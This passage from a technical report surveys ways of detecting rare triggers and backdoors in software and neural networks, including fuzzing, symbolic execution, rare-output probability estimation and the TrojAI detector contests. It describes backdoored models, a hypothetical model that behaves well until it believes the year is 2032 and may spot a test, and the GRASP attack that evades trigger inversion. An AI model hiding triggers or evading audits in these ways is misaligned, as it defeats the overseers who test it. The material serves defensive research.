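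For the 20-bit trigger, the same calculation gives 1,000 × 2⁻¹⁹, or about 0.002. MERO wouldn't put the secret bits on its list, because each one matches the pattern in half of all random inputs. Only the combination is rare, and the trusted design contains no signal that represents it. MERO therefore helps when an attacker uses parts of the system that are already rarely active, but it does no better than random testing against an arbitrary combination of ordinary inputs.

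### One constant in four billion

Software testers often use fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of random or randomly altered inputs and watching for crashes. *Driller* (Stephens, Grosen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the main weakness of fuzzing with a program that reads a 32-bit number and misbehaves only if the number is 19,114,957.

A random fuzzer has one chance in 4,294,967,296 per run of producing the 32-bit number the program checks for. At a thousand runs a second, it would need about 50 days on average. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps any input that reaches new code and changes it further. This doesn't help here, because every wrong number takes the same path through the program, even if some of its bytes are correct. If the program checked the number one byte at a time and stopped at the first mismatch, each correct byte would open a new path, and the fuzzer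 would need only about a thousand changes to the right bytes.

Symbolic execution solves the original program almost immediately. It runs the code with an unknown *x* in place of the number. At the comparison, it splits into two cases, one where *x* equals the constant and one where it doesn't. A constraint solver then looks for an input that fits each case, and returns 19,114,957 for the first. As with neural network verifiers, the amount of computation depends on the structure of the logic rather than on how rare the input is.

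The same structure can cause symbolic execution to fail. In another example from Stephens and colleagues, a program reads 100 characters and misbehaves if exactly 25 of them are the letter B. Each character doubles the number of cases, so symbolic execution may have to consider up to 2¹⁰⁰. A coverage-guided fuzzer does better on this program because it tracks how many times the check for B succeeds and can build on inputs that raise that count.

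### Fuzzing, symbolic execution and both together

Driller combines fuzzing with symbolic execution. It runs a fuzzer until the fuzzer stops finding new paths. Symbolic execution then retraces the paths taken by the inputs found so far and, at each branch the fuzzer has never taken, solves for an input that would take it. The fuzzer continues from those new inputs. Following existing inputs keeps the number of cases small.

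The team compared all three approaches on 126 programs from the qualifying round of the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA for automated systems that find security flaws. Testing ran for up to 24 hours per program. Symbolic execution alone crashed 16 programs, fuzzing alone crashed 68, and Driller crashed 77, including six that neither method had crashed by itself. Driller also had more computing power than the fuzzer alone, with a shared pool of 64 extra processor cores for symbolic execution.

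One of the programs tested electrical designs and accepted a command only if it contained the number 13,980 or 809,110. The fuzzer got stuck almost at once, after reaching 58 blocks of code. Symbolic execution supplied the two numbers and then got past another check, which let the fuzzer reach 271 more blocks. A third round supplied the exact codes for circuit components, and Driller crashed the program after about two and a quarter hours.

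But exact constants were only part of the difficulty. The fuzzer got stuck on 41 programs, and symbolic execution helped it get further in only 13 of them. The two methods together failed to crash 49 of the 126 programs, even though engineers could inspect every instruction.

### Symbolic methods in 2026

Symbolic execution still performs poorly on arithmetic that solvers handle badly, such as sines and cosines. *Defusing Logic Bombs in Symbolic Execution with LLM-Generated Ghost Code* (Bouras and Mechtaev, 2026) tested 53 small programs that each hide an action behind a condition designed to be hard for symbolic execution. KLEE, a widely used symbolic execution tool, triggered 32 to 40% of the hidden actions, depending on its solver. ConcoLLMic, which replaces the solver with a language model, triggered 62 to 66%.

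Their own tool, Gordian, reached 94% by using both a language model and a solver. The model writes helper code for only the difficult fragment, such as a routine that works backwards from a sine and a cosine to an angle, and the solver handles the rest. Gordian then runs each resulting input on the original program, so a faulty helper may waste time but can't produce a false discovery. This check matters because only 45 of 100 sampled attempts to write such backward routines led to an input that reached the target.

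Symbolic execution can now help test much larger programs too. In *Guiding Symbolic Execution with Static Analysis and LLMs for Vulnerability Discovery*, Shafiuzzaman, Desai and colleagues (2026) searched ten open-source projects totaling 6.8 million lines of code. CodeQL, the scanner Bullwinkel's team used to find insecure code, first flagged 87,385 suspicious places. A language model then wrote small programs to test the relevant functions, and KLEE looked for inputs that would cause memory errors. After rerunning these inputs on the unmodified code, the team counted 379 previously unknown vulnerabilities. An AI agent with full access to the code but no symbolic execution found 12, though it used Claude Opus 4.6, and stronger models have come out since.

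The method produced no confirmed findings in curl, OpenSSL or SQLite, three widely used projects whose functions need elaborate preparation before they can run. The count of 379 may include crashes that an outsider couldn't cause through a program's normal inputs, because the test programs call internal functions directly and set up the surrounding data themselves.

### What carries over to neural networks

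None of these experiments involved a neural network, and FANCI's approach is the hardest to transfer. It relies on sparse wiring, where a gate's connections show which few inputs could affect it. In a standard fully connected layer, every unit receives every output of the previous layer, and a small effect from any one of them is normal. A ReLU unit that fires only when 20 inputs are all 1 would stand out, but training can spread the same rule over many units and weights. Thomas Read's pair of formulas showed that even exact logic can implement a rare rule without a gate that rarely fires.

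Branch coverage is little help in fuzzing a neural network, because the network performs nearly the same operations on every input and so has almost no untaken branches. A tester could instead favor inputs that change the network's internal activations or output probabilities. Whether this works depends on whether inputs that nearly match the rare condition produce such changes. Some models in Bullwinkel's experiments reacted to fragments of their trigger, which would give the search a signal to follow, unlike the program with the 32-bit constant.

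Symbolic execution is harder to apply to a neural network mainly because the weights contain no explicit comparison such as "if the input equals this phrase". In the 32-bit program, the constant is visible in the code, and the solver only has to copy it. Treating each undecided ReLU in a network as a branch leads to the explosion of cases that verifiers already face. Bouras and Mechtaev expect Gordian to help most when the difficult code is confined to identifiable fragments, and less when many conditions are entangled. A large trained network is probably closer to the second case.

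Checking every candidate on the original system does carry over to language models. A tester can accept proposed triggers from an unreliable source, such as another model or an approximate search, because running the suspect model with and without each one takes little compute. The methods also apply directly to the ordinary software around a model. If a company's server added a hidden instruction to every prompt on one date, symbolic execution could find that condition in the server's code before that date.

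## Experiments on estimating the probability of rare outputs

A tester who can't find a trigger may still be able to estimate how often one would fire. Researchers call this low probability estimation. The tester fixes an input distribution, a model and an exact test for the bad output, then estimates how likely a random input is to produce that output. Random sampling can't measure a probability far below 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of inputs the tester can run.

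Such small rates still matter, because a trigger that is rare in testing can become common in use. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. To set off this trigger, a tester would have to write convincing news articles from 2032, and a single wrong detail, such as the name of the president, might let the model detect the test. With a good estimator, the tester could instead randomize the uncertain details, so that a tiny share of the articles would be convincing by chance, and estimate the probability of bad behaviour over all of them. An estimate clearly above zero would reveal the trigger before anyone had seen the model behave badly.

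The test for bad behaviour must be strict enough that the model doesn't fail it by accident. Otherwise, ordinary mistakes could account for the whole estimate.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws inputs from a second distribution in which the rare event is more common. It corrects for the change by weighting each input that produces the event by its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the second.

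For the 20-bit classifier, suppose a tester draws each secret bit so that it matches *s* with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5. All 20 bits match in 0.9²⁰ of draws, or about 12%. Each full match is weighted by (0.5/0.9)²⁰, about 7.8 × 10⁻⁶, and the product of the two is 2⁻²⁰, the correct probability. With a thousand draws, the tester would estimate this probability with a standard error of about 9% of its value. Plain sampling would need about 145 million draws for the same accuracy.

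But the tester had to know *s* to favour the right values. If ten of the 20 bits favoured the wrong value, the pattern would appear once in about 29 billion draws, far less often than with plain sampling.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used gradients to choose the new distribution. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and in their experiments it always output the token with the highest one. The gradient estimates how much the target token's logit would rise if a different token appeared in the input. They tried two versions:

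- **Independent tokens.** This method makes helpful tokens more likely at each position separately. It can miss combinations, as when a model outputs the target only if the last two input tokens are the same.
- **Random walk.** This method moves through complete inputs, replacing one token at a time and favouring inputs that give the target a high logit. It adapts Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm that searches for prompts that get past a model's safety training.

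Most methods of searching for bad inputs could be adapted in this way, as long as the tester can calculate the correction for each input.

### Multilevel splitting

Adaptive multilevel splitting writes a small probability as a product of larger ones. It needs a score that rises as an input gets closer to the rare event. Suppose a tester could see how many of the 20 secret bits an input matches:

1. About one random input in 48 matches at least 15 bits.
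2. Of those, about one in 103 matches at least 18.
3. Of those, one in 211 matches all 20.

Before rounding, these probabilities multiply to exactly one in 1,048,576. With 10,000 independent draws at each stage, the standard error would be about 19% of that probability. Plain sampling would need about 29 million draws for the same precision.

The tester cannot directly draw inputs that already match 15 bits, so the algorithm keeps the inputs that pass the first level and replaces the rest with copies of them. It makes small random changes to the copies, rejecting any change that would drop an input below the level. It then raises the level and repeats. The method is called "adaptive" because it sets each level from the latest scores. The copies resemble one another, so the estimate is less precise than it would be with independent draws.

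Researchers had used splitting to test image classifiers by 2019. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, explain that splitting is harder to apply directly to text because a prompt can only change by whole tokens, while a pixel can change slightly.

### Extrapolating from activations

Extrapolation can give a positive estimate even if no sampled input produces the rare output, whereas importance sampling can't. The tester runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to the resulting logits or internal activations, and calculates how much of that distribution lies in the region that would produce the rare output.

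The simplest version fits a normal distribution to the target's logit minus the highest logit. If this difference averages −12 with a standard deviation of 2, it has to be six standard deviations above its average to reach zero, which would happen on about one in a billion inputs under the normal distribution. But a distribution that fits typical inputs well may fit the extremes badly.

Wu and Hilton's main version, quadratic logit decomposition, splits the activations just before the logits into a part along a single direction that is important for the target and a remainder. It then combines the first part from every input with the remainder from every other input. A sample of 65,536 inputs gives about 4.3 billion combinations, and a sorting step avoids checking them one at a time.

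Recombining the two parts helps when the target requires both to be unusual at once, because the sample may contain each unusual part even if no single input has both. In the best case, the method needs about 1/√*p* runs for an event of probability *p*, or about 32,000 for a one-in-a-billion event. If only one part matters, recombining gains nothing. The method assumes that the two parts vary independently, and removing the correlation between them doesn't guarantee independence.

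### The first comparison

Wu and Hilton compared these extrapolation and importance sampling methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. They used eight input distributions, including random hexadecimal characters, English words and tokens from Python code, with each token drawn independently. The rare event was the model outputting a particular target token next. For almost every combination of model and distribution, they chose 256 targets with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵.

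They measured the true probabilities by running each model on 2³² random inputs, about 4.3 billion. Each estimation method had a budget of roughly 65,536 runs. If the true probability is *p* and the estimate is *q*, the loss is

*p*/*q* − ln(*p*/*q*) − 1.

A perfect estimate scores 0, an estimate ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7. These were the average losses:

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
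|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Normal distribution fitted to the logit gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The constant guess represents plain sampling, which would almost never find a hit within the budget. On average, both importance sampling methods beat both extrapolation methods. The random walk was clearly the best method on the largest model. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens, which the independent-token method ignores.

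Even the best estimates were rough. The researchers also scored the methods by squared error in the logarithm of the probability. On the four-layer model, the random walk's score corresponds to a typical error of a factor of five, compared with a factor of 14 for the constant guess. Quadratic logit decomposition improved with more samples, but its loss levelled off above those of importance sampling, which suggests that its independence assumption limited its accuracy.

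### Estimates of zero

Parulekar and Liu returned to this benchmark and found that importance sampling often gave an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest targets, because its searches had found no input that produced them. An estimate of zero has an infinite penalty under Wu and Hilton's loss. Wu and Hilton had avoided this by passing each method's estimates through a formula that turned zeros into small positive numbers, and they chose the formula's constants using the true probabilities of other targets. Nobody would know those probabilities for a real model, so importance sampling's lead in the table partly depends on a correction that a tester couldn't make.

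Their own method applies multilevel splitting to activations instead of text:

1. Run the model on ordinary inputs and record the activations just before the final layer that computes the logits.
2. Fit a distribution to them. They used Student's *t*, which allows more extreme values than a normal distribution.
3. Draw activation vectors from that distribution and score each by how far the target's logit is above or below the highest competing logit.
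4. Raise the level in stages, copying and moving the surviving vectors, until the target has the highest logit.

Activations can change by small amounts, so this avoids the problem of swapping whole tokens. The splitting stage also needs only the last step of the model's calculation. The choice of distribution mattered, since fitting a normal distribution instead typically produced about five times the loss in tuning.

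Quadratic logit decomposition tended to overestimate the probabilities, especially for the rarest targets. The new method's estimates were centred closer to the true probabilities, but its errors varied more from one target to another, and some of its estimates were far too low.

Which method is better depends on how much worse it is to underestimate than to overestimate. Suppose one method's estimates are always ten times too high, and another's are exact for three targets out of four and ten times too low for the fourth. With squared error in the logarithm, the average loss is 5.3 for the first method and 1.3 for the second. With Wu and Hilton's loss, it is 1.4 for the first and 1.7 for the second, so the ranking reverses.

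In the experiments, activation splitting beat quadratic logit decomposition on all three models by squared error of the logarithm, but lost to it under the loss that penalizes underestimates more. Parulekar and Liu propose an adjustable loss that makes the relative penalties for overestimates and underestimates explicit and stays finite when an estimate is zero. When those penalties were roughly equal, activation splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model.

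They suggest that someone auditing a model for catastrophic failures may prefer estimates that are too high, which makes sense if the main danger is approving an unsafe model. But a method that overestimates the smallest probabilities most is poorly suited to distinguishing a one-in-a-billion trigger from no trigger.

Comparisons for the rarest targets are uncertain because a target with probability 10⁻⁹ should appear only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, which gives the "true" probability a standard error of about 48%. Activation splitting may also reach activations that no real text could produce, so Parulekar and Liu recommend checking its results against real inputs and do not treat those results as safety guarantees.

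### Triggers that give no partial signal

Guided methods need some quantity that changes before the rare event occurs. The targets in this benchmark were ordinary tokens that the models rarely ranked first, and had no planted triggers. Their logits could rise gradually as the input changed, so the searches could use them as a guide.

The 20-bit classifier's output, by contrast, doesn't change with a partial match. Its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives importance sampling no information about which bits to favour. Splitting has no intermediate score to use, so it reduces to plain sampling.

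Extrapolation can also fail when a hidden unit is zero on every sampled input and becomes active only when the trigger appears. The samples then contain no evidence of what the unit does when active, so an estimate based on a distribution fitted to them can miss the trigger completely.

Looking further inside the network may restore the signal. For binary inputs, the unit ReLU(*x*₁ + … + *x*₂₀ − 19), used earlier to explain verification, outputs zero until all 20 bits are 1. But the sum of its inputs counts how many bits are 1. A tester could use that sum as the score and follow the three stages of the splitting example, but they would first have to know which unit to watch. Learned triggers that react to fragments also give a signal in the model's outputs.

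Cryptography can remove any useful signal even from the inner layers. Wu and Hilton describe a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit string that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Importance sampling can't find an input with a chosen hash, so it would almost certainly estimate that hash's probability as zero. Yet the probability is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random, which gives 2⁻²⁵⁶.

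Hilton suggests that an estimator could use this kind of reasoning on inputs nobody can produce. A tester could specify the distribution as "inputs whose hash begins with a long string of zeros" without being able to sample from it. An algorithm that used the model's structure might still calculate how the model would behave on those inputs. If they triggered a backdoor, the estimate would be high even though nobody could find an input that triggers it.

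### Estimating from structure

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did their work, is trying to build such algorithms. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example of how using structure can help. Suppose a detector reports a catastrophe only if the model's output meets three conditions. If the conditions are independent and each has a probability of one in a million, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Plain sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to produce one, while estimating the three probabilities separately would take only about three million runs in total.

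Those three million runs give only a rough estimate, because each condition would appear about three times even if the tester checked all three on every run. The larger risk is a shared cause, as in the earlier example of an agent's two milestones. If one hidden trigger makes all three conditions true together, the estimate could be a trillion times too low. The tester has to understand the model well enough to rule this out.

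For example, an estimator can go wrong in this way on the circuit (*x*₁ AND *x*₂) AND (*x*₂ AND *x*₃), where each bit is a fair coin toss. The circuit outputs 1 exactly when all three bits are 1, which has probability 1/8. Each bracket is true a quarter of the time, so an estimator that treats the brackets as independent gives 1/16. An estimator that accounts for *x*₂ appearing in both brackets gets the right answer without running the circuit.

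ARC conjectures that this approach can work in general. Its **matching sampling principle** is, roughly, that every network has a description of its structure, about as long as the network or shorter, that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling in the same computing time. The algorithm must work "mechanistically", meaning that it deduces the answer from the structure instead of assuming that the inputs it has tried represent the rest. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistically".

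The description doesn't have to make sense to a person, so it could be a long string of numbers that only the algorithm can use. To stop the description from simply containing the answer, ARC's full version requires the algorithm to answer many randomly chosen questions about the same network.

The conjecture allows the description to contain information that would be hard to find from the weights. Hilton says an algorithm might need someone to point out a backdoor before it could estimate the backdoor's probability, which is consistent with the proofs about undetectable backdoors. ARC proposes building the description during training, recording structure as it forms. This could help the model's developer, but an outsider with only the finished weights would still have to find the description.

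### Results on random networks

In 2026, ARC researchers tested a mechanistic method on multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks of fully connected layers. The networks had random weights and normally distributed inputs. The method tracks averages, variances and some higher-order correlations from layer to layer, without running the network on any input. The researchers proved that, for any fixed depth, the method beats sampling once the network is wide enough.

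The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each. In some cases, the method matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic operations. It did even better on rare events. With about as much computation as *N* samples, it sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times lower than 1/*N* with a relative error below 30%. If *N* were a million, it would estimate a probability of 10⁻⁸ to within 30%, while a million random inputs would have only a 1% chance of including one that produced the event. The method often took longer to run than sampling because the researchers had not optimised it for their hardware.

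These results don't cover trained networks. The method treats activations as roughly normal and tracks only the simplest departures from normality. Training can make particular complicated correlations important, and a method that ignores them will give wrong answers. A trigger is likely to be this kind of correlation. ARC hopes that a description built during training could be used to identify which correlations the algorithm should keep, but its researchers were still working on this.

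### An easy way to match sampling

One objection to the goal of matching sampling is that an estimator can meet it for a rare event by always answering zero. If an event has probability *p*, the squared error of that answer is *p*². The expected squared error from *N* random samples is about *p*/*N*, so answering zero gives a smaller expected error whenever *N* is less than 1/*p*.

When an event has probability 10⁻⁹ and the budget is 65,536 samples, always answering zero has an expected squared error about 15,000 times smaller than sampling, but it gives the same answer for a model with no trigger. The matching sampling principle measures accuracy by squared error, so an estimator can meet its accuracy requirement without providing any information about a rare event as long as the budget is below about 1/*p*. Once the budget reaches 1/*p*, sampling also has a good chance of producing the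 event.

ARC expects an algorithm that matches sampling on every network to do much better on trained networks, because they have more structure to exploit, but nobody has shown this yet. The result for rare events in random networks does avoid the objection, because it uses relative error, and an answer of zero always has a relative error of 100%. For a similar reason, Wu and Hilton chose a loss that depends only on the ratio between the estimate and the true probability.

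### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the competition platform AIcrowd opened a public contest in May 2026 to find better methods. Contestants write a program that receives the weights of a random network and estimates the average output of each unit in its last layer, within a fixed computing budget. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* states that ARC's existing methods break down as networks get deeper. The organisers allowed sampling but strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid it.

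In the first phase, by contrast, which used networks with 32 layers of 256 units, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a participant's summary, describes a new estimator that worked from the weights and had much lower error than earlier methods of its kind, but still about eight times the error of a carefully designed set of sample inputs. The summary relies on contestants' own write-ups, so it is weaker evidence than an official comparison.

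For the second phase, the organisers switched to networks with 16 layers of 1,024 units, partly to make methods like ARC's more competitive. Submissions closed on 17 October 2026. Even a clear win for those methods would be only indirect evidence about triggers, because the contest scores estimates of untrained networks' average outputs, not estimates of rare events.

### Forecasting rare behaviour at deployment scale

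In the experiments above, the same input always produces the same output. Deployed language models usually choose tokens at random, so one prompt may get a harmful answer only once in thousands of attempts. Parulekar and Liu describe a method by Angell and colleagues (2026) for estimating this probability. It alters the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then uses importance sampling to correct for the change. This required far fewer samples than running the prompt repeatedly on the unaltered model, but it only estimates the risk for a prompt the tester already has.

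Parulekar and Liu also discuss *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, in which Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict how risk will grow as a model receives more queries. The method starts with each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the query produces the target behaviour on any one attempt. It then uses extreme value theory to extend the results of a small test to deployment. Engineers use the same branch of statistics to predict rare floods from shorter records.

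Suppose the highest elicitation probability is typically one in a million among 100 queries, one in 100,000 among 1,000 queries, and one in 10,000 among 10,000 queries. If the trend continues, a million queries will typically include one with a 1% chance of producing the behaviour. A developer could act on that forecast before deployment, even if the small test produced no harmful answers. The real method extrapolates similarly, by fitting a statistical curve to the highest values.

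Such a forecast assumes a regular tail, in which the most dangerous queries in deployment continue the pattern of the most dangerous ones in the test. This is reasonable when risk rises gradually from one query to the next, but a sharp trigger can break the pattern. For the 20-bit classifier, a test of 10,000 random inputs would almost certainly miss the trigger, so every tested input would have an elicitation probability of zero for the flipped answer. The forecast for a million inputs would also be zero, even though about one of them on average would contain the trigger, and the classifier would always get such an input wrong.

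## The TrojAI programme's blind tests of trojan detectors

The TrojAI programme tested detectors on thousands of models with planted triggers, which the benchmark for rare outputs lacked. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, announced the programme in 2019 and started it in 2020 with four lead contractors. According to IARPA's *TrojAI* page, a trigger must be rare in normal use, because a common one would damage the model's ordinary performance and make its users suspicious. The page gives the example of a classifier that tells soldiers from civilians by their clothing but classifies anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian.

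### How the contests worked

TrojAI assumed that a buyer receives a finished model, including its weights, but not the data used to train it. The US standards institute NIST and its partners built 19,264 clean and trojaned models for the contests. The models ranged from tiny malware classifiers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters. Teams received some of the models, labelled as clean or trojaned, to train their detectors, while NIST withheld the test models.

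Each team uploaded its detector as a self-contained program, which NIST ran without a network connection. The program had to give each test model a probability of containing a trojan. This setup kept people from examining a suspect model's answers and guessing the trigger themselves. The scores went on a public leaderboard.

Teams could submit a new version of their detector about every twelve hours, so they could have tuned it to the test models by trial and error. NIST kept a third group of models, the holdout set, to check for this. Reese and colleagues examined submissions to a 2021 image round and found that detectors often did better on the training models than on the test models. The detectors did not do much better on the test models than on the holdout set, so the teams had probably not tuned them to the test models.

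The first round, in June 2020, used image classifiers. Later rounds added models that classify text, answer questions, find objects in photographs, play simple games and recognise malware, and finally language models. Teams also got fewer example models to learn from, down from 1,000 in the first round to 12 in the language model round of April 2024.

The early triggers were coloured polygons on pictures of traffic signs. Some worked only on one kind of sign, in one part of the image or in one colour. To make a trigger work on only one kind of sign, NIST also put the polygon on other signs in the training data and kept their correct labels, so the model had to learn the combination of polygon and sign. Other triggers changed the colours of the whole image, like a photo filter.

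The organisers also wanted detectors to find trojans and not just badly trained models, so they selected accurate models and trained them to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model that nobody has tampered with. False alarms remained a problem throughout the programme.

### Weight analysis

Weight analysis judges a model from its parameters without running it, so the trigger's probability in ordinary inputs doesn't matter. But the trojan must have changed the weights in a way that the detector can recognise. One method described by Reese and colleagues has five steps:

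1. Take a set of models labelled clean or trojaned, and write out the weights of each as a long list of numbers.
2. Subtract the weights of a reference model, which leaves the differences from it.
3. Find the 25 blocks of weights that best separate the two groups, and then the 1,000 most informative individual weights within them.
4. Fit a logistic regression, which multiplies each of these weights by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability.
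5. Apply the same formula to the suspect model.

Other teams used summaries of each layer's weights instead of the individual weights. These summaries included the average weight, the largest weight and the singular values, which measure how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions.

A team from the University of California, San Diego, found one reason why a trojan can be detectable in an image classifier's weights. In the classifier's last layer, each class has its own row of weights. If a trigger sends every kind of image to one target class, that class must respond to a much wider range of features than the others, so its row tends to have unusually large positive weights. The team's detector adds up each row and applies a standard statistical test for a single outlier, which can also identify the target class.

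Comparing individual weights is harder when the models were trained from different random starting points. The units in a layer can be reordered without changing what the network computes, so the 500th weight in one model may not correspond to the 500th in another. Sorting the weights in each block by size removes this problem. On small digit classifiers trained from scratch, sorting raised ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. For models fine-tuned from a shared starting point, the original order is useful, and sorting discards it. On one group of vision transformers, sorting lowered ROC-AUC from 0.98 to 0.81.

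The team from the International Computer Science Institute also found that weight analysis became less accurate as models grew, when the data set and type of trigger were kept fixed. They suggest that a large network can spread a backdoor over many tiny changes, while a small network needs bigger changes that are easier to see. They warn that the comparison is imperfect, because larger models give the detector more features to learn from, so it needs more training examples.

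### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that makes the model misbehave. For an image classifier, a typical search goes like this:

1. Choose a suspected target class, and collect clean images from another class.
2. Put the same adjustable patch on all of them.
3. Run the model, and calculate how changing each pixel of the patch would affect the target's score.
4. Adjust the patch to raise the score, with a penalty for making the patch large, and repeat.
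5. Do the same for other classes. Flag the model if one target needs an unusually small patch to change the label of nearly every image.

The search can find a very rare trigger if a partly correct patch already raises the target's score. This is usually true of trojans trained into neural networks, but not of the 20-bit classifier, where a partial match has no effect. Researchers at Indiana University found that the output of trojaned models tends to change slowly around inputs with the trigger, which makes the trigger easier for a gradient-based search to find. They then designed an attack, GRASP, that changes the model's behaviour around those inputs. It evaded gradient-based inversion, and the backdoor still worked.

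The search can also be slow, because a trigger may affect only one source class, and 20 classes make 380 pairs of source and target. K-Arm, a method from a team at Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts, concentrates on the targets whose patches are shrinking fastest, but picks some at random so that it doesn't drop the right one too early. It cut scanning time by 62 to 99% compared with methods that try every target in full. Object detectors are even harder to scan, since one image can contain many objects and the trigger may affect any of them. Existing scanners took 50 hours on average to check one model, but the contest allowed ten minutes. The same team's ODSCAN finished in a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising objects and classes early.

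Even on a clean model, the search may find a small patch that works. Ex-Ray, another of the team's tools, checks whether a patch works through the same features that normally distinguish the two classes. If it does, Ex-Ray treats the patch as a natural weakness of the model rather than evidence of a trojan.

Text makes inversion harder because a word can't change gradually into another word. PICCOLO replaces an unknown word with a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary. These probabilities can change in small steps, so the search can follow a gradient. PICCOLO finds likely trigger words and then tests whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them, so it doesn't need to recover the exact trigger phrase. On 3,839 text classifiers, its ROC-AUC was around 0.9.

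A detector for text must also ignore words that legitimately change a model's answer. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which pushes a sentiment classifier towards "positive" even when it has no backdoor.

### BAIT and the search for the target text

A scanner that searches for a trigger usually needs to know which output the trigger is supposed to produce. A sentiment classifier has only a few possible outputs, so the scanner can try each one. For a language model, Shen, Cheng and colleagues point out in *BAIT* that the number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of 20 tokens. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) adds that the score such a search tries to improve swings so severely that the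 search often fails to settle on an answer.

BAIT avoids this by searching for the target text instead of the trigger. It relies on the fact that language models learn to predict each token from all the tokens before it. Suppose an attacker trains a model to answer "Michael! He is the best!" whenever a trigger appears. When the model learns to write "He", the preceding text includes both the trigger and "Michael!", so the model can learn to continue the answer from its opening words. Without the trigger, it will almost never begin an answer with "Michael", but if a tester supplies that first word, the model is likely to complete the sentence.

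BAIT uses this property as follows:

1. Take a set of ordinary prompts and one token from the vocabulary.
2. Add the token to the end of every prompt, as if the model had begun its answer with it.
3. Average the model's probabilities for the next token over all the prompts.
4. Add the most likely token and repeat.
5. If the probabilities stay high for a whole sequence, record it as a possible target.
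6. Repeat with every other token in the vocabulary.

After an ordinary first word such as "The", the continuation depends on the prompt, so the averaged probabilities are spread over many tokens. After the first word of a planted target, the model continues with the same text for almost every prompt. BAIT follows several likely tokens at each step, because a small set of prompts gives only a rough average. It flags the model if the best sequence scores above 0.9.

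BAIT's first step takes a million runs if it tries 50,000 first tokens on 20 prompts, whereas finding a five-token trigger could take up to 3.1 × 10²³ guesses. On an ordinary prompt, the probability of the target text is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. If these probabilities are one in a billion and 0.9, random sampling would produce the target about once in 1.1 billion answers. BAIT supplies the first token, so the model then produces the rest with probability 0.9.

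BAIT's designers also proved, under certain assumptions about the training, that the probability of each later target token stays above a lower bound. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports that they tested BAIT on 153 models of eight designs, with six types of attack. BAIT's average ROC-AUC was 0.98, against about 0.61 for the alternatives. Reese and colleagues report the same averages for 125 models, where the alternatives were optimisation methods that searched for a trigger and a target together. The 125 included three closed models that the team had fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, so BAIT does not always need access to the weights.

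A successful BAIT scan reveals the text that the backdoor makes the model write, but not the trigger. It also requires that text to be nearly the same every time. The models in Bullwinkel's experiments wrote different insecure code for each task, so there was no fixed sentence for BAIT to recover.

### Results by round

The table gives the best ROC-AUC that Reese and colleagues list for each approach in 14 rounds. The scores come from different teams' accounts, so small differences between the columns mean little. A dash means they list no score.

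| Round | Trigger inversion | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 0.91 | – |
| Image classification, August 2020 | 0.91 | – |
| Image classification, December 2020 | 0.92 | – |
| Image classification, February 2021 | 0.93 | – |
| Sentiment of text, March 2021 | 0.95 | – |
| Question answering, September 2021 | 0.92 | – |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
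| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Game-playing agents, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Game-playing agents, August 2023 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Language models, April 2024 | 1.00 | – |

These figures probably overstate how well trigger inversion works. The full list covers 17 of the programme's 25 detection data sets, which the chapter describes as rounds where the method performed acceptably. Results also varied a lot between teams. In three of the early image rounds, one team's inversion method scored between 0.61 and 0.71, while the best scored above 0.9.

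Neither approach was always better. Weight analysis did well when the models were similar, as in the first object detection round, which used two network designs and one data set. The second round used more designs and several data sets, and trigger inversion was clearly ahead.

The network traffic models classified connections as coming from ordinary software or from a botnet, a group of hijacked computers. To build a trigger, the organisers used SHAP to find the bytes that mattered most to a clean model, then set some of them to unusually common or unusually rare values. A global importance ranking would help little in finding such a trigger, because the trigger's bytes are important in clean models too. Reese and colleagues don't explain why detectors did so poorly in this round.

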